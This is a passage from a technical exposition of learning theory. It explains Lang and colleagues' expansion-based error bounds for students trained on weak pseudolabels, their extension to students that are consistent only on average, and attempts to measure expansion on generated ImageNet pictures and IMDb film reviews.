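The bound is 0.12/0.72, or about 0.167, when the teacher error is 0.10, the weak error is 0.12, c_rel = 0.8, q = 0.02 and the student is fully robust. It rises to about 0.217 if the student is not robust on 5 per cent of T_i.

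Only the student's consistency on T_i matters here, and the bound still applies to a student that copies the teacher on S. Such a student has zero weak error, so its bound is ν_T + q. Copying is still a problem, as the bag-of-words student shows. It labels every uncovered review negative, but it labels positive reviews containing "incredible" positive. It is therefore not robust at any uncovered positive review that has a paraphrase with "incredible" and without "horrible". If most uncovered positive reviews have such a paraphrase, ν_T is close to 1 and the bound is vacuous.

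### Counting the correct answers as well

If the uncovered inputs also have neighbours in S_i^bad, some of the student's disagreements with the teacher must correct the teacher's errors. A robust student that is right about an uncovered review must also be right about its paraphrases, including those the teacher mislabelled. The one-sided argument doesn't use this fact, so it allows for the case where all of the disagreements fall on correct pseudolabels.

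Theorem B.2 of Lang and colleagues therefore uses two expansion factors. The family M(T_i, F) of robust mistakes expands into S_i^good with factor c₁, and the family M′(T_i, F) of robust correct answers expands into S_i^bad with factor c₂. Let v be the share of T_i on which the student is robust and right, so that u + v = 1 − ν_T. When both u and v exceed q, the student disagrees with the teacher on two separate groups of inputs, and

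err(f, ỹ | S_i) ≥ (1 − α) · c₁ · u + α · c₂ · v.

For example, one class might have 1,000 covered and 1,000 uncovered reviews, with 100 wrong pseudolabels and a fully robust student that disagrees with the teacher 120 times. Both factors are 0.8.

- In the one-sided argument, every 10 mistakes on T force 7.2 disagreements with correct pseudolabels, so 120 disagreements leave room for about 167 mistakes.
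- In the two-sided argument, a student that is right on all of T already has to correct 80 of the 100 wrong pseudolabels, which leaves 40 disagreements. Ten mistakes on T add 7.2 disagreements with correct pseudolabels and remove 0.8 corrections, a net cost of 6.4. The remaining 40 disagreements therefore allow at most 62.5 mistakes.

The proof has to deal with two other possibilities. If u is at most q, the robust mistakes may have too few neighbours to limit them, and the bound is q. If u exceeds q but v does not, the student is robustly wrong about nearly everything in T_i, and its correct answers are too few for their expansion to help. To exclude this, the theorem covers only students with

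err(f, ỹ | S_i) + ν_T < c₁(1 − q − α).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.704. A robust student that is wrong on at least 98 per cent of T_i has a weak error of at least 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.98, or about 0.706, which is too large to meet the condition.

With c₁ = c₂ = c_rel, the outcome is Theorem 4.2:

err(f, y | T_i) ≤ (1 + α/(1 − 2α)) · ν_T + max{q, (err(f, ỹ | S_i) − c_rel · α) / (c_rel(1 − 2α))}.

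When the factors c₁ and c₂ differ, the second entry in the maximum becomes (err(f, ỹ | S_i) − c₂α) / (c₁(1 − α) − c₂α). The published statement of Theorem B.2 multiplies the first term by the robust share, but the proof and Theorem 4.2 multiply it by the non-robust share. The next table keeps the teacher error at 0.10 and the weak error at 0.12, and uses c₁ as the factor in the one-sided bound.

| c₁ | c₂ | q | ν_T | One-sided bound | Two-sided bound |
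|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 2% | 0% | 16.7% | 6.25% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 2% | 5% | 21.7% | 11.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 10% | 0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 2% | 0% | 16.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 2% | 0% | 44.4% | 21.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 2% | 0% | 44.4% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 2% | 0% | 13.3% | 2.5% |

As c₂ approaches zero, the two-sided bound reduces to the one-sided bound. For a robust student and a small enough q, the two-sided bound is lower whenever the one-sided bound is below 100 per cent. When the factors c₁ and c₂ differ, the two-sided bound also requires c₁(1 − α) > c₂α. Otherwise an additional mistake on T would remove more forced corrections than it added disagreements with correct pseudolabels, and a student could fit the teacher better by being wrong on T. With equal factors, the condition is α < ½.

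Each of these bounds applies to one class, and a useful result needs a low bound in both, because a student that calls everything negative has no errors on T_0 but is wrong on all of T_1. Suppose that the values in the first row hold for both classes and that the teacher covers 6 per cent of each. Theorem B.1 gave 6.8 per cent on the covered inputs for c_rel = 0.8, so the student's error on all inputs is at most about 6.3 per cent. The bound from *Fast and Three-rious* is 96 per cent for the same coverage and teacher error. The student's error bound is slightly lower on uncovered inputs than on covered ones because Theorem B.1 uses only the neighbours of correctly answered inputs, while Theorem 4.2 also uses the neighbours of mistakes.

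### Independent views as the limiting case

Under Blum and Mitchell's independence assumption, c_rel was 1 and q was 0 for covered inputs. The same values hold for uncovered ones, because whether the teacher abstains also depends only on its own view. A student that is wrong on 5 per cent of S_i^good must then be wrong on 5 per cent of T_i too. Since the student is again robust everywhere, Theorem 4.2 reduces to

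err(f, y | T_i) ≤ (err(f, ỹ | S_i) − α) / (1 − 2α).

This bound is identical to Blum and Mitchell's and to the one for covered inputs. With c_rel below 1, the student's error rates on S and T may differ. Lang and colleagues compare this with an older assumption in domain adaptation, which limits how much the probability of any student's mistakes can change from source to target. They suggest but do not prove that robustness and good expansion together make that change small.

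The bound also bears on how often a teacher should abstain, which is partly up to the engineer. *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag, 2022) ranks pseudolabelled inputs by how well each label agrees with those of its nearest neighbours in a pretrained network's representation space. It then trains only on the best-ranked fraction, using some true labels to choose the size of that fraction. On benchmark tasks, this raised accuracy by up to 19 percentage points over training on every pseudolabel.

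Under independence, this could happen because the bound has 1 − 2α in its denominator. If α = 0.30 and the student's weak error is 2 points above α, the bound is 5 per cent. If discarding half of the pseudolabels lowers α to 0.10, the 2 points might grow to 2.8 because there is less data, but the bound still falls to 3.5 per cent. This calculation is only a rough guide to their method, because selection by nearest neighbours depends on the features the student uses. The discarded inputs will therefore differ from the retained ones in those features, which independence rules out.

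### What the bounds guarantee

Theorems B.3 and 4.2 bound the student's average error over all the uncovered inputs of one true class. With q = 0.02, the student can be wrong on every input in a group that makes up 2 per cent of T_i or less while the average stays low.

A larger group is also at risk if it has no neighbours in S. On the ring of 95 cells with a detached island of 5, suppose the teacher labels only an arc of 20 ring cells, leaving 80 cells uncovered. A student that is right on the ring and wrong on the island is fully consistent and contradicts no correct pseudolabel. Its mistakes have no neighbours in S, so expansion holds only if q is at least 5/80, or 6.25 per cent. Neither bound can then be lower than 6.25 per cent.

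Ring cells more than 16 cells from the arc have no covered neighbours either, but chains of neighbours connect them to the arc. A student that is right near the arc and wrong only among these remote cells must change its label somewhere in between. This makes it non-robust on at least 33 of the 80 uncovered cells, so its ν_T is at least 41 per cent. A low bound therefore excludes such a student, even though the proofs use only one step of neighbour links.

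Cai and colleagues prove that additional unlabelled inputs can help with a region like the island if they fill the gap between it and the rest of the class. Their general theorem assumes expansion on a third distribution that contains both source and target, and requires the student to be consistent on it. Labels can then propagate to a target that has no direct connection to the source. More unlabelled data does not help if no inputs connect the island to the rest of the class.

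The bounds do not identify which predictions are wrong. The student can be wrong even where it is robust; u measures these robust mistakes, which can make up 6.25 per cent of T_i in the first row of the table. Conversely, many of the non-robust predictions may be right, since the proof counts them as errors only for lack of information about them.

The bounds also average the error over each true class, but a user sees only the predicted class. Suppose that 5 per cent of the uncovered reviews are positive and that the student is wrong on 6.25 per cent of each class. True positives then make up about 4.7 per cent of all uncovered reviews and false positives about 5.9 per cent. More than half of the student's positive predictions are therefore wrong, even though the bound of 6.25 per cent holds in both classes.

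As in the correction theorem, neighbours from different classes affect these bounds only through the non-robust share, because a student that labels both correctly is not robust at either. The bound is therefore above zero even for the true labelling. Its weak error is α, so the second term is 3.1 per cent for the values in the first row. If 5 per cent of T_i has neighbours in another class, the non-robust inputs add 5.6 points, giving a bound of 8.75 per cent. Wider neighbourhoods lower the bound only if the gain in c₁ and c₂ outweighs the increase in ν_T.

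## Students that are consistent only on average

The bounds so far count an input as non-robust if the student gives any of its neighbours a different label. By that standard, ordinary networks are non-robust on almost all inputs. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) trained a network in the usual way on the CIFAR-10 pictures, and it classified 94.4 per cent of the test pictures correctly. Accuracy fell to 1.25 per cent when they made the most damaging change they could find to each picture, altering no pixel by more than 8/255 of its range. Random changes within the same limit did far less harm. For 84.2 per cent of the pictures, the network correctly labelled at least 95 per cent of the randomly changed versions.

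The gap grows with the input dimension d. The worst change of length ε moves an input by ε towards the nearest class boundary, while a random change of that length moves it only about ε/√d in that direction. For two Gaussian classes, Robey and colleagues prove that requiring a linear classifier to be right on all but a fixed share of random changes lowers its accuracy by an amount that shrinks as 1/√d. If it has to be right on every change, the loss in accuracy doesn't shrink as d grows.

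A student like this network would have a non-robust share ν close to 100 per cent, which makes every earlier bound useless. Yet such students regularly beat their teachers. Lang and colleagues also cite experiments in which adversarial training did little to improve pseudolabel correction or coverage expansion. They therefore extend their theorems to students that usually give an input and its neighbours the same label, even if every input has some neighbour that the student labels differently.

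### Most neighbours instead of all

Let r(f, x) be the probability that the student disagrees with itself between x and a random neighbour:

r(f, x) = P(f(x′) ≠ f(x) | x′ ∈ N(x)).

More probable neighbours get more weight in r(f, x). The student is η-robust at x if r(f, x) ≤ η. Setting η = 0 gives the earlier standard.

The average of r over a set of inputs, γ, limits how many of them can fail to be η-robust. Each input that fails contributes more than η to the average. If a share ν of the inputs fail, the average is at least νη, so

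ν ≤ γ/η.

By Markov's inequality, a student that disagrees with 2 per cent of neighbours on average (γ = 0.02) is η-robust on at least 90 per cent of inputs for η = 0.2, and on at least 60 per cent for η = 0.05. The true share may be much higher. For example, a student that disagrees with exactly 2 per cent of the neighbours of every input is η-robust on all inputs for η = 0.05, although it is not robust on any input by the earlier standard.

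Another advantage of γ is that it is easy to estimate. An engineer can draw one random neighbour for each of a few thousand inputs and count the disagreements, without searching for the worst neighbour.

### Links that a student can afford to break

Simply replacing "robust" with "η-robust" makes the earlier theorems false. A small example shows why. A class contains 98 uncovered inputs, each with 1 per cent of its probability, and 20 covered inputs, each with 0.1 per cent. All the pseudolabels are correct, and all 118 inputs are neighbours of one another. Every uncovered input therefore has every covered input as a neighbour, so expansion from the uncovered inputs to the covered ones is the best possible, with c_rel = 1.

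A student that is right on the 20 covered inputs and wrong on the other 98 never disagrees with the teacher, so its weak error is zero. Its output at each uncovered input matches its output on 98 per cent of the neighbourhood, so it is η-robust there for η = 0.02. The one-sided bound for uncovered inputs would therefore put its error at zero, but its actual error there is 100 per cent. The covered inputs contribute all of the expansion but make up only 2 per cent of each neighbourhood, and η-robustness allows the student's output to differ on that much.

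The same problem arises in graph theory. Kwok, Lau and Lee (2015), in *Improved Cheeger's Inequality and Analysis of Local Graph Partitioning using Vertex Expansion*, point out that adding links of tiny weight between all pairs of nodes would raise a graph's ordinary vertex expansion to 1, however poorly connected it was before. They instead use a robust version of vertex expansion from earlier work on random walks by Kannan, Lovász and Montenegro, which measures the size of the smallest set of outside nodes that receives at least half of the weight leaving a given set.

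Lang and colleagues adapt this idea to data. Their example graph has a node for every possible input and a link between every two neighbours, with weight

w(x, x′) = P(x) · P(x′).

For two sets, w(V, U) is the total weight of the links between members of U and members of V. The size of the η-robust neighbourhood of U in A is

P_{1−η}(U, A) = min{P(V | A) : w(V, U) ≥ (1 − η) · w(N(U), U)},

where the minimum is over all sets V of inputs. In other words, an opponent may delete any neighbours of U that together carry at most a share η of its link weight, and tries to leave as little of A as possible. A family of sets satisfies (c_rel, q, η)-robust expansion on (A, B) if

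P_{1−η}(U, A) > c_rel · P(U | B) for every U in the family with P(U | B) > q.

When η = 0, this is the earlier condition. In the example, a link between two uncovered inputs has weight 0.0001, and a link from an uncovered input to a covered one has weight 0.00001. The opponent can delete 10 of the 20 covered inputs when η = 0.01 and all 20 when η = 0.02. At η = 0.02, robust expansion is then zero, so the theorem no longer applies to the student that is wrong on every uncovered input.

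This version counts every link of U, whereas the version Kwok and colleagues use ignores links inside the set. It must count them all because η-robustness limits a student's disagreement over the whole neighbourhood, and all of the permitted disagreement may fall on links into A.

### Why enough links survive

Theorem 4.3 of Lang and colleagues states that the bounds for covered and uncovered inputs still hold if robust expansion replaces expansion and η-robust points replace robust ones. The formulas don't change, except that ν is now the share of inputs at which the student is not η-robust. The families of sets that must expand now contain the η-robust mistakes or the η-robust correct answers.

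The key step is Lemma B.2. Let U be a set on which the student is η-robust everywhere, and call a link broken if the student gives its two ends different labels. For a single x′ in U, the broken links have total weight

P(x′) · P(x ∈ N(x′) and f(x) ≠ f(x′)) ≤ η · P(x′) · P(N(x′)).

The right-hand side is η times the weight of all the links of x′. Adding up over U, the broken links carry at most a share η of the link weight of U, so the unbroken ones carry at least 1 − η. Let Ñ(U) be the set of inputs that at least one unbroken link connects to U. Every unbroken link ends in Ñ(U), and therefore

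w(Ñ(U), U) ≥ (1 − η) · w(N(U), U).

This makes Ñ(U) one of the sets V in the definition of the robust neighbourhood. So Ñ(U) contains at least a fraction P_{1−η}(U, A) of A, which is larger than c_rel · P(U | B) by robust expansion.

The earlier proofs then go through with Ñ(U) in place of N(U), because all they need from a neighbour is that the student gives it the same label as some member of U. With Markov's inequality, the one-sided bound becomes

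err(f, y | T_i) ≤ γ/η + max{q, err(f, ỹ | S_i) / (c_rel(1 − α))},

where γ is the average disagreement over T_i. Theorem C.3 extends the argument of Wei and colleagues, in which mistakes spread to correctly labelled inputs, in the same way.

A student that copies the teacher still cannot satisfy the correction theorem. At any input where the student is both correct and η-robust, all links to wrongly labelled inputs are broken, so they carry at most a share η of the weight and the opponent can delete them all.

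### The price when coverage is low

Lang and colleagues do not calculate what robust expansion requires of a teacher that labels few inputs, but it follows from their definition. In both the preprint and the NeurIPS version, the definition allows V to lie entirely outside A. If U sends at most a share η of its link weight into A, then V can be the part of U's neighbourhood outside A, and the robust neighbourhood in A is empty.

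Suppose the two-word rule covers the neighbours of an uncovered review about as often as it covers reviews in general. Then about 6 per cent of the review's link weight leads to covered reviews, so η has to stay below about 0.06. Even below this limit, robust expansion is weaker than plain expansion. If a fraction a of U's link weight leads into A, the opponent can delete roughly a fraction η/a of that weight, starting with the inputs that have the most probability per unit of link weight. This leaves at most a fraction 1 − η/a of the original neighbourhood in A.

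A large η therefore weakens expansion, while a small η raises the limit γ/η on non-robust inputs. The next table shows both effects on the one-sided bound, with a teacher error of 0.10, a weak error of 0.12 and a c_rel of 0.8 before any deletions. The calculation generously assumes that all of the 6 per cent leads to correct pseudolabels and that q is negligible.

| η | Most that is left of the neighbourhood in A | Non-robust inputs, γ = 0.02 | Bound, γ = 0.02 | Non-robust inputs, γ = 0.002 | Bound, γ = 0.002 |
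|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 83% | no limit | none | up to 20% | 40% |
| 0.02 | 67% | no limit | none | up to 10% | 35% |
| 0.03 | 50% | up to 67% | 100% | up to 7% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 17% | up to 40% | none | up to 4% | none |
| 0.06 | 0% | up to 33% | none | up to 3% | none |

The bound is at least 97 per cent for a student that disagrees with one neighbour in 50, whatever the choice of η. It is about 35 per cent for a student that disagrees with one in 500, and 16.7 per cent for one that is robust everywhere.

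The two-sided bound is even harder to use because it also needs robust expansion into the wrongly labelled reviews. In the IMDb test set, the rule covers about 8 per cent of the negative reviews and 4 per cent of the positive ones. Only about 0.8 per cent of all negative reviews and 1.3 per cent of all positive ones get wrong pseudolabels, so under the same assumption about neighbours, η must be below 0.008 and 0.013 respectively. By Markov's inequality, guaranteeing that at most 5 per cent of the uncovered negative reviews are non-robust then requires a student that disagrees with fewer than one neighbour in 2,500.

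These limits reflect a real danger, which is that a student can be consistent on most of a review's neighbours and still get the review wrong. At an uncovered positive review, the bag-of-words student contradicts itself only on paraphrases that contain "incredible". If these make up about 3 per cent of the review's neighbours, the student is η-robust there for η = 0.05, although it gets every such review wrong. A theorem that uses only the student's weak error and η-robustness cannot give it a low error bound.

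There are two ways to soften the problem. One could estimate the η-robust share directly instead of using Markov's inequality, which assumes the least favourable spread of disagreements, but for an η of 0.008 this would take hundreds of paraphrases per review. One could also drop the links between uncovered reviews, so that 100 per cent of an uncovered review's remaining neighbours are covered instead of 6 per cent, and η can be much larger. But γ then has to be low on the remaining links, and a student that disagreed with 2 per cent of all neighbours might disagree with a third of the covered ones.

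### Consistency by training and by accident

Training can make a network consistent on most of a picture's neighbours without making it robust to the worst one. For each picture, Robey and colleagues drew random changes and trained on the few that caused the highest loss. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test pictures that meet each of three standards.

| Training method | Right on the original picture | Right on at least 99% of random changes | Right after the worst change found |
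|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
| Ordinary, on randomly changed pictures | 94.2 | 79.2 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4 | 82.3 | 47.1 |
| Worst few of the random changes | 93.8 | 88.6 | 0.7 |

Their method gave the best result on random changes and the worst under attack, so one kind of consistency can improve while the other gets worse. Adversarial training improved both but lowered ordinary accuracy by ten points. These figures can't be used as γ in the expansion theorems, because they count correct labels rather than agreement, and because the random changes are uniform noise rather than neighbours drawn from the data.

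The bounds of Lang and colleagues include the non-robust share but not its cause, so they apply equally to a network trained for consistency and to one that happens to be consistent. Wei and colleagues train for consistency with the penalty R_B, whereas the SentenceBERT student is probably consistent because of its pretrained features. The theorem can explain why a consistent student beats its teacher, but it does not predict that ordinary training will produce a consistent student.

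Lang and colleagues suggest also using the theory to design training, by choosing neighbourhoods and a class of students for which expansion holds, then looking for the student that fits the pseudolabels while staying as robust as possible. A penalty on disagreement with random paraphrases would lower γ directly. For a teacher with low coverage, the penalty should give extra weight to paraphrases that introduce one of the teacher's words, because a student whose predictions change across those paraphrases can have a small γ and still be wrong on every uncovered input.

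## Measuring expansion on real data

The bounds discussed so far take the expansion factor as given. It is difficult to measure on a real dataset, partly because a sample of ordinary size contains almost no neighbouring inputs, so one cannot count how far a set grows. Expansion must also hold for every small set, and even 100 inputs have about 10³⁰ subsets. Lang and colleagues point out that checking all subsets exactly is coNP-complete. A single set that fails to grow refutes expansion, but no known method can always confirm quickly that no such set exists, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Researchers have therefore measured expansion only for a few sets produced by a trained classifier.

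### A search through generated pictures

Wei and colleagues dealt with the shortage of neighbours by using pictures generated by BigGAN instead of photographs. BigGAN is a network that turns a category and a random vector into a picture. A small change to the vector gives a slightly different picture, so they could search for neighbours that no sample would contain.

Wei and colleagues grouped the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into ten classes such as dogs, trucks and fungi. A network trained on 1,000 generated pictures per class classified 93.74 per cent of further pictures correctly, so its mistakes have a probability of 0.0626. The researchers then took 200 new pictures from each class. For each one, they adjusted the random vector that generated it, using gradient descent to search for a nearby picture that the network misclassified. For 20 per cent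 of the originals, they found one within a distance of 19.765. If pictures up to this distance apart count as neighbours, the neighbourhood of the mistakes has a probability of about 0.2, 3.2 times that of the mistakes themselves. The search may have missed some neighbours, so the true ratio could be higher.

The neighbours looked very similar to the originals. The nearest pictures in a training set of 100,000 generated images were much further away, as expected if the population expands but a sample does not. Wei and colleagues describe the distance as an average change of 0.024 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure matches the squared distance divided by the number of pixels (128 × 128), but the root-mean-square change in a colour value is larger, about 0.09.

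The test covers only one set, all the mistakes together. The correction theorem requires every set up to that size within each class to expand by a factor above 3, and smaller groups of mistakes may expand by less. The tested set meets the additive condition by a wider margin, since the correctly classified neighbours have more than twice the probability of the mistakes, but it is only the largest set that has to expand. The ratio also depends on the radius, and Wei and colleagues did not measure μ, the share of inputs with close variants in another class, at the radius they used.

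A generated distribution may expand more than a real one. The generator is a continuous function of its random vector, so its pictures of one category form a connected set. Real photographs of that category may include isolated groups, and a generator may leave out rare kinds of picture. The test therefore makes expansion plausible for realistic pictures but does not establish it for ImageNet.

Wei and colleagues also used the generated pictures to study how a student corrects its teacher's errors. The network, acting as teacher, supplied pseudolabels for 100,000 further pictures. A student trained on these with the VAT consistency penalty was 95.69 per cent accurate, removing almost a third of the teacher's errors. Its error rate of 4.3 per cent is below the theorem's upper bound, which would be 5.7 per cent if every set of mistakes expanded 3.2-fold and μ were zero.

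The student was right about 67 per cent of the misclassified neighbours from the search, leaving aside those so close to their originals that the teacher had probably misclassified both. It corrected more of the neighbours that were close to their originals than of those further away. The theory predicts this pattern, but there is another possible explanation. The search looked for pictures that the old network got wrong, so many of them probably lie just across its decision boundary. A new network with a slightly different boundary could correct some of them without help from neighbours. The experiment did not include a student trained without the consistency penalty, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

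Other theorists have relied on this test. *Cost-Sensitive Self-Training for Optimizing Non-Decomposable Metrics* (2023) cites Wei and colleagues as having shown that expansion is realistic for vision. *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?* (2021) also cites them for experimental justification of expansion, although it concerns text labelled by the language model GPT-3 and their test involved no text.

### Expansion within the sample

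*Label Propagation with Weak Supervision* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2022) analyses a method whose expansion condition concerns the training sample, which makes the condition much easier to measure. Label propagation links sampled inputs that lie close together and weights each link. It then assigns every input a score between 0 and 1, keeping the known true labels fixed and minimising the weighted sum of squared differences in score across links. In the paper's version, an extra term also keeps the scores close to the labels of a weak teacher, such as a hand-written rule.

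Their error bound groups inputs by how many links separate them from the nearest true label. For each group, it divides the weight of the links leading out to the next group by the weight of those leading back towards the labels. These ratios multiply from group to group. Without the extra term, links between different classes three groups further out count eight times as much in the bound if every ratio is 2, and one eighth as much if every ratio is ½. Trusting the weak teacher more lowers the ratios but adds the teacher's errors to the bound.

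One can compute all the weights from the sample, but still needs true labels to find the links between classes. However, the sample has to be well connected. Pukdee and colleagues note that a graph whose links mostly join inputs of the same class can be highly disconnected in practice, in which case labels never reach some parts of it. Their bound also concerns the scores of the sampled inputs, whereas the expansion theorems concern a student's predictions on the whole population. To measure expansion for those theorems, one has to create the neighbours that the sample lacks.

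### One generated neighbour per input

Lang and colleagues do this with what they call a neighbourhood oracle. For relative expansion on a pair (A, B), a sample from B is enough to estimate the share of B that a set U occupies. To estimate the share of A that its neighbours make up, the oracle n takes an input x from A and returns one of its neighbours in B. If n(x) is in U, then x is certainly a neighbour of U. The estimated factor is

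ĉ(U) = (share of the sample from A with n(x) in U) / (share of the sample from B in U).

The oracle returns only one neighbour per input, so it undercounts, which makes the estimate of expansion conservative. If a review has 50 paraphrases in B and 49 of them are in U, the review still counts as out of reach when the oracle returns the one outside U.

For the correction theorem, if we ignore robustness, U contains the reviews with correct pseudolabels that the student gets right. The oracle rewrites a review with a wrong pseudolabel so that the teacher labels it correctly. The estimate ĉ is therefore the student's accuracy on these rewritten reviews divided by its accuracy on the reviews whose pseudolabels were already correct.

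Sampling error is another problem, since the sample may miss a low ratio by chance. Lang and colleagues can limit this error because their theorems require expansion only for sets that some student can produce. They prove (Theorem 5.1) that, with high probability, ĉ(U) exceeds its population value by at most order √(VC/n_A) for all these sets at once. Here n_A is the number of inputs sampled from A, and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family of sets can divide in every possible way. With two classes, the family of mistakes has a VC dimension no larger than that of the students. The formal version also assumes that every set in the family occupies at least some minimum share of B, and the bound is inversely proportional to this minimum share.

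The theorem shows that finite data can suffice in principle, but it requires far more data than the film-review experiment has. A linear classifier on 768 SentenceBERT features has a VC dimension of 769, and the test set contains only about 100 negative reviews with a wrong pseudolabel. With the constants in the formal theorem, an error below 0.1 would require hundreds of millions of such reviews. If a single student is fixed before the measurement, ordinary sampling error applies instead, and 100 reviews are enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 8 percentage points.

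Even on a fixed sample, finding the set with the lowest ratio is intractable. Lang and colleagues trained the student five times, each time on a random 80 per cent of the covered training reviews, and used the lowest of the five ratios. They decided when to stop training using only the pseudolabels of the other 20 per cent.

Unlike the oracle, this search can overestimate expansion, because a sixth student might have a lower ratio. Five independent training samples would give 95 per cent confidence only that at most 45 per cent of all possible samples lead to a lower ratio, and these five overlapped heavily. This matters less for the five students themselves, because the proof of each bound uses only that student's own sets, which Lang and colleagues measured directly.

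### Results for the film reviews

Lang and colleagues built the oracle for the IMDb reviews with two language models. A paraphrasing model, prevented from using the words "incredible" and "horrible", turned a covered review into an uncovered one. GPT-4 then rewrote a sentence of the paraphrase to include whichever of the two words the original lacked, which reversed the pseudolabel. After each step, Lang and colleagues rejected the text if a classifier trained on the true labels put it in a different class from the original.

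The next table shows the percentage accuracy on the test reviews, with group sizes in brackets. The SentenceBERT figures are averages over the five runs.

| | Covered negative (4%) | Covered positive (2%) | Uncovered negative (46%) | Uncovered positive (48%) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-word teacher | 89.5 | 67.1 | no labels | no labels | |
| Bag-of-words student | 89.5 | 67.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 50.1 |
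| SentenceBERT student | 95.5 | 69.1 | 85.8 | 74.9 | 81.8 |

The same SentenceBERT classifier was 89.4 per cent accurate when trained on the true labels of all 25,000 training reviews. The weakly trained student came within eight points of this using only about 1,200 pseudolabels, almost a fifth of them wrong. The student's results on positive reviews were unstable, with a standard deviation of nearly 5 points between runs.

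Lang and colleagues measured expansion only for the SentenceBERT student. They calculated the bounds from the lowest expansion factors and the highest weak errors of the five runs. The one-sided bounds in the table follow from the same measurements.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error rate, α | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Highest weak error | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| c_rel from correct to wrong pseudolabels | 0.848 | 0.497 |
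| Bound on covered reviews (Theorem B.1) | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Highest true error on covered reviews | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| c₁, from mistakes on T to correct pseudolabels | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| c₂, from correct answers on T to wrong pseudolabels | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Two-sided bound on uncovered reviews (Theorem B.2) | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| One-sided bound on uncovered reviews (Theorem B.3) | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Highest true error on uncovered reviews | 0.16 | 0.29 |

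For covered negative reviews, c′ is 0.862 and the bound is

(0.12 − 0.11 × 0.725) / (1 − 0.190) ≈ 0.05.

This is less than half the teacher's error rate, and the student corrected many of the teacher's mistakes. For positive reviews, c′ is 0.596 and the bound is 0.37, which is above the teacher's error rate, and the worst of the five students was slightly less accurate than the teacher. Lang and colleagues conclude that their theory can distinguish the two cases. However, a bound above the teacher's error rate only means that correction isn't guaranteed, and on average the students were two points more accurate than the teacher on these reviews.

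The bounds are close to the observed errors partly because of how the estimate works. If the student gives each mislabelled review and its rewritten version the same label, the share of the teacher's mistakes it corrects is exactly ĉ times its accuracy on the correctly labelled reviews, and with two classes the bound equals the true error. The calculation essentially measures the student's accuracy on paraphrases of the mislabelled reviews and converts it into an error rate. Close agreement is evidence that the student treats the two versions alike, as the theory requires, but the bound is calculated from the student's answers, so it isn't an independent forecast of the error.

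The figure of 0.04 for covered negative reviews also conflicts with the accuracy table, where the student's average error on this group is 4.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. At least one of five runs with these statistics must have an error above 5 per cent. So the two results must come from different runs or different reviews, and the worst student may have slightly exceeded the bound.

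### Two different results on uncovered reviews

The two-sided bounds are much lower than the one-sided ones for both classes because they account for the measured expansion into wrong pseudolabels. Averaging the two-sided bounds, weighted by group size, gives an upper bound of about 34 per cent on the student's total error, compared with an observed 18 per cent.

The bound for uncovered negative reviews is fragile, however. With the rounded values from the table, it is

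(0.12 − 0.98 × 0.11) / (0.16 × 0.89 − 0.98 × 0.11) = 0.0122 / 0.0346 ≈ 0.35.

The published value is 0.37. Rounding can easily explain the gap, because the numerator and denominator are both small differences between larger numbers. Weak errors of 0.116 and 0.124 both round to 0.12, but they give bounds of 0.24 and 0.47 respectively. For positive reviews, the same change in weak error moves the bound only from about 0.33 to 0.35.

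The low c₁ of 0.16 causes this sensitivity. It means the student is wrong about paraphrases of correctly labelled "horrible" reviews only about a sixth as often as about uncovered negative reviews in general. This is probably because reviews that call a film "horrible" are clearly negative even without that word. The student probably makes more of its mistakes on milder complaints, few of which have a paraphrase containing "horrible".

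### Expansion in the direction of the earlier theorem

Lang and colleagues also measured expansion in the direction that Wei and colleagues' argument uses, from the student's mistakes on wrongly labelled reviews to correctly labelled reviews. The factor was 0.17 for negative reviews and 0.32 for positive ones. The restated theorem requires a factor above α/(1 − α), which is 0.12 for negative reviews and 0.49 for positive ones, so it applies only to the negative reviews.

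There it would give a fully robust student a bound of about 6 per cent, nearly as good as the 5 per cent from Theorem B.1. But each percentage point of non-robust reviews can raise that bound by more than 7 points, compared with about a quarter of a point in Theorem B.1. With these neighbourhoods, the argument that spreads correct answers works better for both classes, though a different choice of neighbours might change that.

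### Robustness and true labels

None of the published bound values for the film reviews includes the non-robust share, so they are not guarantees about the student's error. Lang and colleagues left it out because they were looking for evidence of expansion. The omission may not matter much for covered negative reviews, where the bound stays below the teacher's error rate until about a quarter of the reviews are non-robust.

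On uncovered negative reviews, it matters a great deal. Theorem B.2 requires the weak error and the non-robust share to add up to less than c₁(1 − q − α), which is at most 0.142. With a weak error of 0.12, the theorem no longer applies once 2.2 per cent of these reviews are non-robust. Within that limit, each point adds about 4 points to the bound. (The coefficient in the published theorem would be negative here, because a simplification in the proof fails when c₁ and c₂ are so far apart. The line before it gives the correct coefficient, 1 + c₂α/(c₁(1 − α) − c₂α).)

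Fewer than 98 per cent of reviews would probably pass so strict a test. More would meet the milder standard of η-robustness, but that standard requires robust expansion, which the experiment did not measure.

The classifier that filtered the paraphrases may also have biased the factors. It used the same SentenceBERT features as the student, so it tended to reject paraphrases that a classifier with those features is likely to misclassify. The student probably made fewer mistakes on the rest. This would raise the factors that count correct answers, such as the 0.98 for negative reviews, and lower those that count mistakes, such as the 0.16.

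The measurement requires true labels at every stage, to separate correct pseudolabels from wrong ones, to find the student's mistakes and to train the filter. Engineers who rely on a weak teacher do not have these labels, and if they did, they could measure the student's error directly. Lang and colleagues therefore present the procedure as a test of their assumptions that has no practical use in training for now.

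### Later measurements

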